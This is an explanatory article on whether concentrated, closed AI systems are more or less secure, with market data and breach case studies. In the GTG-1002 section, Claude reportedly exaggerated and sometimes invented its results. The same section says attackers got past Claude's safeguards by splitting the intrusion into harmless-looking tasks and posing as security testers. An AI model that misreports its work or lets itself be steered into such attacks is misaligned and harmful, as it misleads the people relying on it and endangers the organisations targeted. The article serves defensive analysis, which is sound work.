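# Centralisation and decentralisation as security properties of AI systems

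## What do centralised, closed and homogeneous mean in security?

Much of the world's artificial intelligence runs on systems from a handful of companies, and security specialists disagree about whether that makes it safer. Having fewer systems, and keeping them closed, gives clearer checkpoints, where an operator or authority can inspect, refuse or stop use of a system. But it may also concentrate risk and make everything that depends on those systems alike.

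Both claims can be true at once. People on each side often say "centralised" when they mean one of four things: how many operators there are, who holds control, whether outsiders can obtain the system, and how alike the systems are. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

### Four properties

The number of operators is a count of the organisations that run a system or supply a service. Concentration is the extent to which an activity, asset or service rests with a few operators, so it also depends on their relative size. A market with forty suppliers is highly concentrated if two of them do nearly all the business.

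Control is centralised when one party can make decisions for the whole system, change it or stop it. Decentralisation spreads control or operation over several parties, none of which can decide for all the others. Machines in thirty countries are still under centralised control if one team can push an update to all of them.

A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and which people can use only through the developer's service or a licensed host's. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Attackers can still probe a closed model, since anyone with an account can send it requests and study the answers.

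Homogeneity, or monoculture, means that many systems share the same components and so may share the same flaws. It depends on what the systems contain, regardless of who runs them.

Three arrangements that exist today show how the properties come apart.

| Arrangement | Operators | Control | Access | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms build products on one model | Many | Mostly with the model's developer | Usually closed | High |
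| One firm offers several unlike models | One | With that firm | Closed, open-weight or both | Low among the models, high in the platform around them |
| Thousands of hosts run the same open-weight model | Thousands | With each host | Open-weight | High |

The first arrangement is the usual way to build an AI product. A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring program may come from three unrelated companies and still send every question to the same model.

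Microsoft is an example of the second. In late 2025, its platform for building AI applications gave more than 80,000 customers access to over 11,000 models, according to Advanced Television's *Research*, a trade-press summary of cloud spending. The model count overstates the variety if some entries are versions of one another. Customers can still choose between models from different developers, but Microsoft runs the accounts, billing and network for all of them.

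The evidence for the third is unusually good. For their *Silent Brothers* project, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for computers running Ollama that strangers could reach over the internet. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. The researchers found 175,108 of these hosts in 130 countries, with a little over 30% in China (The Hacker News, 2026). No company runs this collection of machines, and no one can switch it off. The researchers could not establish what kind of network nearly a fifth of the hosts were on, which makes it hard to know whom to warn.

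Yet the hosts were very similar. Three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, ranked first, second and third whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days online. About 48% of hosts used the same format for compressing a model to fit on ordinary hardware. SentinelLABS sum this up as "distribution is decentralized, but dependency is centralized". They warn that a flaw in how such compressed models handle certain text could affect a large part of the population at once, though they report no such flaw. The scan could detect only machines that their owners had left open to the internet, so it is a poor guide to carefully run private installations. The headline count also overstates the size of the population, because 36% of hosts appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

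### What security protects

Security has three goals. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, such as a patient's question or a developer's unpublished weights. Integrity means that nobody can alter the training data, the model or its answers without permission. Availability means that the service works when somebody needs it.

An arrangement that helps one security goal can harm another. Suppose a company keeps a secret model on one server, which is down 1% of the time and has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that leaks the model. The company copies the model to five such servers, whose outages and break-ins are independent. All five are down together only 0.01⁵ of the time, or one part in ten billion, so availability improves. But a thief needs only one copy, and the chance that at least one server leaks the model during the year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about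 4.9%, nearly five times what it was.

If the five servers are instead identical, whatever breaks one breaks them all. The service is again down 1% of the time. The risk of a leak also falls back to 1%, because a thief who fails at one server fails at all of them. Homogeneity therefore removes both the availability gained from the copies and the added risk of a leak. Real servers lie somewhere between fully independent and identical, and much of the dispute over AI is about where AI systems lie in that range.

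Publishing a model's weights involves a similar trade-off. The developer permanently gives up the confidentiality of the weights, but a hospital that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' data to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw the tool. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and can fix a fault for every customer in one update, but customers hand over their data and lose the tool whenever the service stops.

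Two further terms describe where a loss begins and how far it reaches. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to get in, such as log-in pages, the interface that other programs use, staff accounts and suppliers' software. Each new operator adds to it, and so can a single setting. For example, Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but its owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one line of configuration. A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. A model service can have a small attack surface, with few, well-guarded entry points, and still be a single point of failure for ten thousand products.

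Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the second term to AI as a whole in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure," they write. A few models, most of them from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of those models can therefore spread to every application built on it, across several sectors at once. Such a fault is hard to catch by testing before release, because neither the developer nor a regulator can see all the ways customers will use the model. Repairing it afterwards disrupts customers' operations. Bengio and colleagues add that separately developed models may process information in similar ways, in which case counting suppliers would exaggerate the protection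 that variety gives.

This is an argument from structure. The passage doesn't estimate how often a fault spreads like this or how much damage results, and when the series began there was little research to base an estimate on. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little work on predicting or reducing single points of failure in AI. The argument's premise, that reliance rests on few suppliers, is easier to measure.

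### The layers of an AI service

How centralised an AI system is depends on which of its layers one measures, because each has its own degree of concentration. A question typed into an AI product goes through an application, the program the user sees. The application may pass it to a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many models over one connection. The model relies on software libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code, and runs on specialised chips in a data centre that usually belongs to a cloud company. A single company may occupy several of these layers.

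At the hardware level, chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the *AI Chip Sales* database from the research group Epoch AI. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely in chips of its own design. These are the newest complete figures, but they are rough because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

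Owning chips is also different from using them. Most developers of the most capable models do not own the chips they use to train and run those models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explorer shows. The chip owners can therefore control these developers' access to computing power. A tentative Epoch AI estimate from May 2026, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, suggests that these developers also account for less than half of AI compute use so far.

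In the cloud layer, the three largest companies hold about three-fifths of the market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports third-quarter figures from Synergy Research Group of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, a total of 61%. The total had been rising slowly until then, from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 62% and then 63% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). The apparent drop in 2026 may be partly due to rounding, but it is consistent with the arrival of newcomers, including SpaceX with 3% and CoreWeave, which supplies AI developers, with 2%. The AI company Anthropic, whose main business is in a higher layer, also has 2%. These shares cover all cloud services, so they are only an approximate guide to who hosts AI.

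The model layer has the best-known number but the weakest measurements. That number is 88%, the share of business spending on access to language models that goes to three developers: Anthropic (40%), OpenAI (27%) and Google (21%). It comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the yearly market report of the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025, they surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies, weighted the answers by the size of each company's use, and compared the results with published finances.

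Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, so its ranking needs to be checked against another source. a16z, another venture capital firm, surveyed large companies and ranked OpenAI first, with about 56% of their spending. The two surveys are unlikely to both be right about who leads, but in both, most of the money goes to the same few developers, which is what matters for concentration.

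The 88% figure is also becoming dated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts spending on deploying AI in business at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier, and market shares can shift considerably during such fast growth.

Payment records from 2026 are a more independent source, but they measure something slightly different. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks which AI suppliers its mostly American customers pay. In April, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, The Decoder reported. By August the figure for Anthropic was 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These percentages count customers rather than spending, and a business that pays both companies is counted in both, so they cannot confirm the 88%. They do show that each supplier reaches about a third or more of the businesses in the sample.

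A standard way to compare concentration between layers is to divide one by the sum of the companies' squared shares. The result is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. It is about seven for the 2026 cloud shares and about three and a half for the model shares from Tully and colleagues. If those shares are roughly right, the model layer is about twice as concentrated as the cloud layer beneath it.

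It is also mostly closed, at least among large companies. In the same survey, open-weight models accounted for 11% of use, down from 19% a year before. But Tully and colleagues found that start-ups and independent developers were rapidly increasing their use of Chinese open-weight models.

Market share is a poor measure of how much other products depend on a library or gateway. Much of this software is free, so a project with hardly any revenue may be part of thousands of products. In the Ollama scan, which covers only one part of this software, nearly half the hosts depended on the same compression format. A gateway can also matter more than its income suggests because it may hold its customers' access keys for every model they use. A customer who spreads work over five developers can therefore still have a single point of failure for all five.

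Applications are far more dispersed. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) covers nearly 20,000 businesses that take payments through Stripe and whose core product depends on AI. Revenue across the index rose 103% in the year to early November 2026, against 41% for the typical business, so the larger ones are pulling ahead. Even so, a buyer of AI software has thousands of sellers to choose from. But if these businesses buy models in the proportions that Tully and colleagues found, nearly 90% of their spending on model access goes to the same three developers.

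## Why might a few closed systems be easier to guard?

When thousands of AI products send their requests to the same three developers, anyone who wants to stop a particular misuse has only three companies to deal with. Each company can pay for a large security team, and a regulator can get to know them all. An attacker whom all three turn away has few other options.

An attacker who can choose among providers of AI models needs only the laxest one, so the number of providers can matter a lot. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance of letting the attacker through, independently of the others. With three providers, the chance that at least one lets the attacker through is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With eighty, it is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. To get back to 6%, each of the eighty would have to cut its failure rate from one in 50 to about one in 1,300. These figures are only illustrative, because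 real providers don't fail independently and a patient attacker can try the same one repeatedly.

The argument also requires closed models, since someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need a provider. A closed model has four main checkpoints: the sale of chips, the training run, hosted access and updates.

### Chips and training runs

Chip sales are the earliest checkpoint. Because five companies design most of the world's AI chips, a government with authority over those companies can require a licence for large orders. The application shows who is buying, how many chips they want and where the chips will go, and the government can refuse it. The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

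Refusing a sale of chips stops a project before any model exists. But refusal is imprecise, because the authority cannot tell from an application what the chips will eventually compute. After delivery, the authority sees little of how they are used unless the owner reports it. The buyer can also resell the chips or, unless the rules cover rental, rent them to someone who could not have bought them.

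A large training run is the next point at which authorities can intervene, and its size makes it hard to hide. Regulators usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. A common threshold for special scrutiny is 10²⁶ FLOPs. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size would take about 29,000 of them a hundred days. Few organisations have that many. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud company can see who the customer is and how much computing they use, though not necessarily what they are training. An authority can require the developer to report the run and test the model, or order the developer to stop.

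Closer inspection is possible if the developer cooperates. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job they run, recording the chip-hours it used, who started it, and its model, data and purpose. The totals would show how much computing goes into making models more capable and how much into serving customers. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

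Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations. They would have about as much access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. Few people have the skills for such close inspection, so it might be feasible at five companies but not at five thousand. This is one reason some proposals would go as far as putting the most capable AI in a single project.

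### Hosted access and updates

The company that hosts a closed model can tie each request to an account and usually to a means of payment. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers, programs trained to recognise misuse. It can also refuse a request, slow an account down or close it.

Logs can reveal misuse that screening one request at a time would miss. A request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from the network's owner or from an attacker. If the same account scans thirty unrelated networks in a week, an attacker is the more likely explanation. Only someone who can see all thirty scans can notice the pattern, and a host with a large market share sees more of them than a small one.

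Monitoring has drawbacks, though. A host that keeps records of requests to catch attackers is also storing its customers' secrets. Deleting the records immediately avoids this but leaves little to search afterwards. Filters that stop attackers may also block defenders, whose requests can look much the same.

Developers can still guard a hosted model after release by updating it. When a developer learns of a trick that gets round a hosted model's safeguards, it can retrain the model or add a filter for every customer at once. If the fault is too serious to repair, the developer can withdraw the model the same day.

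None of this works on published weights. The developer can delete the download page and release a better version, but every existing copy keeps working. Anyone with a copy can refuse the new version or remove the safeguards with further training. If nine in ten of the 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts installed a fix, about 17,500 would still lack it. People who wanted to use the model for an attack would presumably be among the last to install it.

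Closed release has an advantage when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, because a developer can publish private weights later, after more testing, but cannot recall them once they are public. The advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure, since stolen copies cannot be recalled either.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

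Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing the code to exploit it and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

The group got past Claude's safeguards in two ways. Its software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. The operators also posed as employees of real security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. A filter that judged requests one by one would have had little evidence of an attack.

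Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several a second. Each target could see at most the attack on its own network, but Anthropic could see the traffic behind all of the attacks and treat them as one campaign. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the classifiers it uses to catch cyber misuse. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no model provider could have detected the campaign from its traffic, banned the accounts or notified the targets.

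But by the time Anthropic stepped in, a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. Claude had mapped internal networks, collected log-in details and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one case it had created a hidden account so the attackers could return. Evidence suggests the group passed its access to other teams, and closing its Claude accounts did not remove any back doors in victims' networks. Anthropic also banned the accounts a few at a time, so some presumably stayed active for part of the ten days.

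Detection limited the damage, but so did Claude's mistakes. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting log-in details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. A later model that made fewer such mistakes could have done more harm in the same time.

The case shows that a host can catch a skilled group. Anthropic evidently still finds such groups, since Malpedia, an index of threat research, lists 37 group designations under the misuse report that the company published in September 2026. That count doesn't show how often a host succeeds, because it leaves out any groups the company missed.

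### The Dragos study

Inference providers are companies that run AI models for others, and many host models they did not develop. Customers can reach many of these providers through a gateway called OpenRouter, which advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*).

In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos published a test of what happens to prompts sent to AI services. The company had seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are secrets planted so that any use of them reveals a leak (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account (anoni.net, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). If anyone opened the link or tried a key, the researchers could work out which prompt that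 person had read.

The planted prompts, sent between July and November, revealed that attackers had broken into three providers and had been stealing data for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew until the researchers told them. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

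In late October, the researchers sent a couple of hundred keys to the provider with the largest breach, with each key in a single request, during a few short windows. The attacker stole all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. In some cases, the attacker tried the keys within hours. One attacker also seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because the same rented server used secrets from both.

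Some of the stolen requests used a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider promises not to store the prompt. Moore wrote that such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller, in France, took credentials from two prompts and tried them by hand on the servers they seemed to belong to. Customers could be exposed without choosing this marketplace. A different routing service was quietly passing some of its traffic on to it, including one of the credentials this seller tested. That service has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding traffic there.

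Developers handled prompts badly too. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Separately, the Chinese developer MiniMax's security monitoring was itself a privacy failure. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from anoni.net's Chinese edition, reports MiniMax's response to OpenRouter's announcement on 24 November. MiniMax said the monitoring had been saving links from some forwarded requests and automatically visiting some of them, and that it had turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed.

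OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes the gateway's response. OpenRouter removed three providers but did not name them or say whether they were the three with break-ins. It withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points through which providers offer particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It notified all customers who might have been affected, began adapting the researchers' method for regular use, and will require assurances before it restores the label. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

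Rašić argues that the system worked as designed and that unnamed providers broke their promises. That description fits the marketplace sellers, but not the three providers whose traffic an intruder was copying. His advice to choose exact providers instead of letting the gateway pick makes sense in both cases.

The marketplace is the study's strongest evidence in favour of concentration. Anyone with a computer could become an operator there, the cheapest seller won the business, and customers could not know who was reading their prompts. The three breaches are harder to interpret, because Dragos has not named the providers, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were small. There is also no comparable breach rate for large providers. The study found problems at large companies too. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request.

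The number of companies that handle each request matters, as well as the total number of operators. Each company that forwards a request can read all of it, so a prompt that passes through a gateway, a reseller and a host could leak from any of the three. Dragos therefore considers going directly to the company that runs the model the least exposed way to use a hosted service. It recommends that most teams self-host only for their most sensitive work.

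The clean-up also depended on a central point. All the requests passed through OpenRouter, so it could cut off three of the eighty providers and warn the affected customers. The providers would have been slow to police one another.

### Attacks that go round the checkpoint

A developer can monitor only the use of its own models. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see GTG-1002's use of Claude but none of the group's other activity. If the group had sent half its tasks to another company's model, each developer would have seen only half the campaign and had less of a pattern to notice.

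Attackers already spread their work over several AI models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026. The attackers had used both OpenAI's models and Claude. If attackers keep using several models and platforms, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that no single observer will have enough data to detect attacks reliably.

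One response is to have fewer providers, so that each sees more. Mittelsteadt and colleagues instead propose that model developers, cloud companies and other operators send signs of attack to a shared exchange, which would look for patterns that none of them could see alone. This would give many operators some of the visibility of a central provider while leaving them independent. It depends on companies reporting promptly and in a compatible form, so the proposal includes a common standard for alerts.

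Neither approach works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a possible future in which sophisticated attacks come from places where no model provider or cloud host can intervene. Much of the equipment for such attacks already exists. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing tools, and the model was the main component it had to get from a company. As open-weight models improve, guarding the hosted ones will stop fewer attacks.

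### The limits of compute thresholds

The training checkpoint has a similar gap, because a threshold catches only the runs that exceed it. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Developers usually keep such figures secret. A regulator that looked only at runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

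Better algorithms are the main reason. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the training-compute threshold alone.

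A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take a tenth of that in about fifteen months. A hundred-day training run would then need about 2,900 H100 chips instead of 29,000, and far more organisations have the smaller number.

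This is a problem for plans that rely on watching the largest computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points to one proposal that would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If training runs below 10²⁶ FLOPs can produce leading models, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit those advances, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, notes in a reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, so its largest may still have exceeded the threshold.

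The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. He estimates that the leading models are at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, a rule intended for monitoring the few large developers could reduce their number further. Exempting small companies, as Anthropic's wording suggests,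 would avoid much of that cost, but a small company that trained a highly capable model would then escape the check.

Regulators could also measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. A limit of this kind also depends on developers disclosing their results. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs voluntarily, but a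 developer with something to hide could decline.

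## Does concentration make systems easier to hack?

A closed system's checkpoints work only while the company that runs them keeps intruders out. Critics of concentration argue that such a company is easier to hack, which can mean that a break-in is more likely to succeed, more worth attempting, or more damaging if it succeeds. Concentration affects each of these differently.

### Likelihood, reward and damage

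Concentration could make an attempted attack more or less likely to succeed. Success depends on the target's defences, which concentration doesn't weaken in itself, and a large company can usually spend more on them than a small one. But a large company also has more staff, suppliers and software, all of which add to its attack surface.

Concentration has a clearer effect on the thief's reward. Suppose an attempt costs a thief $200,000 and succeeds 5% of the time. If a database is worth $10 million to the thief, an attempt brings in $500,000 on average, more than it costs. If five companies each hold a fifth of the data, an attempt on one of them brings in only $100,000 on average, half of what it costs. A thief who compares expected return with cost will attack the large database but not the small ones. To remove the incentive, the large database's owner would have to cut the thief's chance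 of success below 2%.

Small databases lose this protection as attacks become cheaper. If the cost of an attempt falls to $50,000, each of the five is worth attacking too. AI may well lower the cost that far. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system has already carried out an intrusion from start to finish. Hackers looking for a challenge and spies may not care about the cost.

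Damage is the harm a successful break-in does to the victim and everyone who depends on it. It rises when many customers' data or keys are stored in one place.

The three effects can offset one another. Suppose a large company attracts ten times as many break-in attempts as a small rival, but each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed. Intruders will then get into both companies about equally often. If the large company also has ten times as many customers, each break-in there may harm ten times as many people, but an individual customer is no more likely to be a victim there than at the rival.

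### Copied and divided assets

How the number of holders affects security depends on whether each holder has the whole asset or only part of it.

An asset is copied if every holder has all of it, like the secret model on five servers in the earlier example. If each of n holders independently has a chance q of losing the asset in a year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, that chance is 5% for one holder and 22.6% for five.

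A lone holder may attract more attacks, but it is safer than the group of five until those attacks push its risk past the group's 22.6%. Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% risk because it faces one serious attempt a year. If all five attempts fall on a lone holder instead, its risk is also 22.6%, so concentrating the same attacks on one target doesn't change the overall risk. The lone holder does worse if its prominence attracts more attackers, and better if it has stronger defences. If it halves the chance that each attempt succeeds, it can face ten attempts a year and still be slightly safer than the group.

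An asset is divided if each holder has a separate part. For example, a million customer records could be held by one company or split equally among five. If each company has a 5% chance of being breached each year, the average loss is 50,000 records a year in both cases. The single company has a 5% chance of losing every record. With five companies, if breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach is 22.6%, but usually only one company is breached and 200,000 records are lost. The chance of losing every record is about three in ten million.

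Dividing the data therefore makes breaches more frequent but smaller. It reduces the average loss only if smaller collections attract fewer attempts. If the small companies have weaker defences, dividing the data can increase the average loss. At a 10% risk each, they would lose an average of 100,000 records a year.

| Asset | How organisations hold it | Effect of having fewer holders |
|---|---|---|
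| Model weights | Copied | Fewer places to steal them from; each theft still takes the whole model |
| Customer data | Mostly divided among providers | Fewer but larger breaches |
| Credentials | Often pooled by service providers | A larger haul from one break-in, which may open other systems |

The case for having few holders is clearest for model weights. The risk depends on the number of places with a copy, which can be large even at one developer. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected them to move the weights entirely into data centres.

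The techniques used to build a model are harder to confine than its weights. RAND, an American research organisation, points out that a developer can keep weights in one secure place, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people. A rival who steals the know-how could train a similar model without the weights.

Customer data is mostly divided, because each provider holds its own customers' records. But when a company gives those records to an outside supplier, the data becomes a copied asset with two holders.

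Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are valuable because they give access to accounts and systems. A service that stores them for many customers becomes what Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, called a "credential warehouse". He spoke to SecurityWeek after an incident at Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products. The incident may have exposed keys to many companies' accounts with AI developers.

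A customer can limit this risk by giving each supplier its own key, which opens only the data that supplier needs. An attacker who steals one key then gets only that data. If five suppliers instead hold the same key to all the customer's data, an attacker can get everything by breaching any one of them.

### The Mythos access

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 of them in its Firefox browser. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, to help them strengthen their defences before a wider release. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day Anthropic announced the plan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

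One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's access. They then guessed the model's online location. Hart, in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, explains that they based the guess on details of Anthropic's other models, which had leaked in an earlier breach of Mercor, a company that makes AI training data.

The group gained access to a running model, but there is no report that they took its weights. Anthropic could therefore still shut them out, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. The company told reporters it was investigating. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

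Sharing Anthropic's model Mythos with more people made a leak more likely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

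That is an argument for fewer holders, but a shorter customer list might not have prevented this leak, because the group got in through a contractor working for Anthropic, not through one of the 40 companies. Centralised control may also have helped the group a little. One company had set up all the models, so the group could use details about some of them to work out where another would be.

The reward was high because Mythos was scarce and famous. Few people would go to such trouble for a model anyone could rent. Hart argues that Anthropic, by promoting Mythos as too dangerous to release, made it an obvious target for criminals and for hackers who wanted a challenge.

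The known damage was small. Bloomberg's source said that the group used Mythos regularly but not for hacking. Lindner inferred that China must already have got in too, but his only evidence was how easy it had been for the forum. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log the use of its models, so it had the means to notice the intruders. Yet the access became public through a reporter. The group avoided hacking tasks partly so as not to alert Anthropic, and a few people trying out a chatbot are much harder to spot than a campaign like GTG-1002.

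### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, intruders broke into its systems twice.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It has not said how the intruder got them. The company first reported that the intruder had reached keys and tokens stored by a limited number of customers. By 9 November, investigators had found a wider loss that included account and billing information and, for some customers, datasets and incomplete model weights (David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*).

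The other break-in began at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October, the attacker used that company to reach the machines and run an unauthorised program (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The attacker got into tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

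At least three customers have traced losses to Fireworks. Uber's was the largest by known number of people affected. On 7 October, an intruder used a supplier's credentials to reach Uber's cloud storage and took driver's licence images and personal details. The theft affected 149,346 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). The credentials were valid, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

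Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, a day before the theft from Uber, but told Uber only on 9 October. Uber then cut its data connections with the supplier, so an earlier warning might have helped. When thousands of customers rely on one company to detect an intruder, any delay in telling them leaves all of them exposed.

The coding company Cursor suffered a longer chain of thefts, which Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* sets out:

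1. The attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from a storage area the two companies shared.
2. The data consisted of records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. A few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. With those credentials, the attacker got into other online tools that Cursor used and took archived source code, customer support data and more credentials.
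4. On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's users would download them.

The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. The first key could only read data, but the theft ended with the attacker distributing software, so counting the files in the shared storage would have greatly understated the possible damage.

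A hack of Fireworks AI compromised transcripts of conversations with the note-taking company Notion's AI. According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's customer workspaces, and most could not be linked to anyone. Fireworks first notified Notion on 2 November.

Concentration increased the potential damage, because one supplier held data or keys for all three companies. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. If the companies had used three equally secure suppliers, the average number of victims might have been the same, but an attacker would have needed three break-ins to reach all three.

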